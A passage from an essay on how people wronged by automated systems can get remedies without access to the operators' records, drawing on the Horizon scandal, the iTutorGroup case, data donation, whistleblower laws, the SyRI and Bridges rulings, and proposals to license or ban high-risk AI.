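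Led by Alan Bates, 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office as a group. Fujitsu's engineers had kept a "Known Error Log" of faults in the system. The Post Office resisted disclosing it, arguing among other things that it was irrelevant and belonged to Fujitsu. After the claimants got it, experts could compare thousands of entries with what subpostmasters had described. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

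In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems. Hundreds of other convictions still stood in January 2024, when a television drama caused public outrage. That May, Parliament passed a law quashing the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as a group. The people it covered did not have to prove that Horizon had miscalculated their own accounts, which would often have been impossible after twenty years.

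The 2024 law is strong evidence that people can get a remedy without their own records. As with California's unemployment lockouts, politicians corrected a wrong for many people at once. But Parliament acted on facts about Horizon that had come out in court. The subpostmasters could get a remedy without individual records only because other people had obtained the general records about Horizon, and by then many subpostmasters had lost their homes or died.

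### Who should prove that a computer works?

Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed replacing the presumption with a duty to disclose. Paul Marshall and colleagues recommended in 2020 that anyone relying on contested computer evidence should first hand over basic information, such as the known faults and how the operator managed them. If that information was missing or revealed serious problems, the party relying on the evidence would have to prove the system was reliable. Most parking tickets and phone records would pass at the first step, so courts would not have to return to the old rule requiring proof in every case.

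Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. It suggested leaving out everyday material such as text messages and digital photographs, which few people dispute, and focusing on evidence that software generates. The presumption was still law at the end of 2025.

The Horizon presumption and the EU's presumption of defect both determine who loses when evidence is missing. Courts should generally place the risk of a missing record on whoever could have kept it, because nobody else can reduce that risk. The argument is especially strong in a criminal trial, where the accused may go to prison.

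### The applicant who changed her birth date

A person can sometimes do without the operator's records by testing the system herself. Wendy Pincus, who was over 55, applied for an online teaching job with iTutorGroup in 2020. According to the complaint that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) filed in 2022, the company rejected her at once, then offered her an interview when she reapplied with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical information.

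The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, turning away more than 200 qualified Americans. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000. Pincus had no log and no access to the code. Her case comes closest of those here to disproving the strong claim, although only the company's applicant records could identify everyone else who deserved a share of the money.

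Few systems are as easy to test as iTutorGroup's, which asked for a date of birth, applied a fixed rule and answered immediately. Mara couldn't safely repeat the experiment, because she doesn't know about the eviction and could get into trouble for giving a landlord false information.

Researchers can find subtler discrimination by sending many matched applications. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American employers and reported in a 2022 paper that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. Such a gap is hard to prove against a single company. If a tester sent one employer 1,000 applications, half with each kind of name, and about a quarter got replies, a gap of nearly three points could easily arise by chance. Even when these tests show that an employer treated the groups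 differently, they don't show whether software or a recruiter was responsible.

When a company withholds its records, users can donate what they see. Researchers at New York University recruited thousands of volunteers in 2020 to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021, citing users' privacy. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project asked people in 2018 to request their credit reports and donate them, and journalists analysed more than 2,000.

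The browser extension needed no cooperation from Facebook, although the company could obstruct the research. OpenSCHUFA depended on the right of access, so it still required requests, which thousands of volunteers made instead of researchers. People who choose to donate their data may also differ from those who don't.

### Evidence from employees

An employee can reveal facts that no outside test would find. The Post Office had long denied that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC in 2015 that his team had done so, and he later testified for the subpostmasters. His disclosure gave their lawyers a specific claim to test against Fujitsu's records, though it didn't prove what had happened in any one branch.

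New laws protect some people in his position. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In the EU, the AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

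SB 53 would not protect an engineer who reported faulty name-matching at a small tenant-scoring company, because the company doesn't develop frontier models. General employment law might protect the engineer if the matching was illegal. The European protection is broader, but it applies only when there is a breach to report, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

Whistleblowing gets information from someone who worked at the company instead of from the company. It suits secrets that many people know and a few think are wrong, but it can't reveal an error that nobody at the company has noticed.

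### When secrecy is itself the wrong

The judge in the Houston teachers' case treated secrecy as a wrong in itself, and courts outside the United States have done the same. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine people's data and flag them for possible welfare fraud, but wouldn't reveal how it calculated the risk. Civil-rights groups and a trade union sued, and they did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because it was not transparent or verifiable enough.

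The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result that August, when Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The police had never checked whether the software was biased, and the manufacturer treated the training data as confidential. The court held that the police had breached their equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased, although Bridges hadn't shown that it was.

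Grozdanovski compares this with a Brazilian ruling against ViaQuatro, which operated cameras in São Paulo's metro that could estimate passengers' emotions, age and gender. The court found a breach of consumer law because the company had not told passengers clearly what the cameras did. He thinks such rulings may mean courts increasingly look for evidence of probable harm instead of harm that has already happened.

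These cases show that not every remedy depends on learning what a system did to anyone. A court can order an organisation to stop using the system without that information, if the law makes the organisation responsible for knowing it. But a wrongly flagged person won't learn from such an order what to correct or how much money she lost. The Dutch, British and Houston rulings also depended on duties of public bodies.

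### Banning a system or approving it first

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale would apply the same reasoning before anyone uses a system. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), they propose treating high-risk AI as unlawful by default until its developer has justified it to a regulator. They would put the burden on the developer because an individual can rarely discover a violation and prove it.

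This is a strong objection to relying on information rights. In the invented chain of stages at the start, only 36 of 1,000 people wronged by a scoring system obtained a remedy. A regulator who found the fault before launch would protect all 1,000, including the 500 who never knew that the agency used a system. The regulator could easily find Mara's problem by giving the software court records for 10,000 pairs of people who share a name and counting how often it confused them.

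Approval also delays useful systems along with harmful ones, and large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. A regulator may lack the staff to examine thousands of products, or grow too close to the companies it licenses. The AI Act mostly avoids these problems by letting providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, but this gives up much of the benefit of an independent check.

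Bans require less information to enforce. Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited certain uses, including most software that infers emotions at work or in schools. A job applicant doesn't have to show that such software misread her face, only that the employer used it. But she can't tell from a video call whether it is running, so an inspector or an employee still has to find out. Bans also make sense only for uses that are nearly always harmful, and few people would ban all checks on prospective tenants.

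A licence for Mara's scoring system would also cover only what the regulator examined. The letting agency could later change the threshold or start counting missing income as zero, or a data broker could supply a wrong record. The regulator would need the agency's logs to discover any of this.
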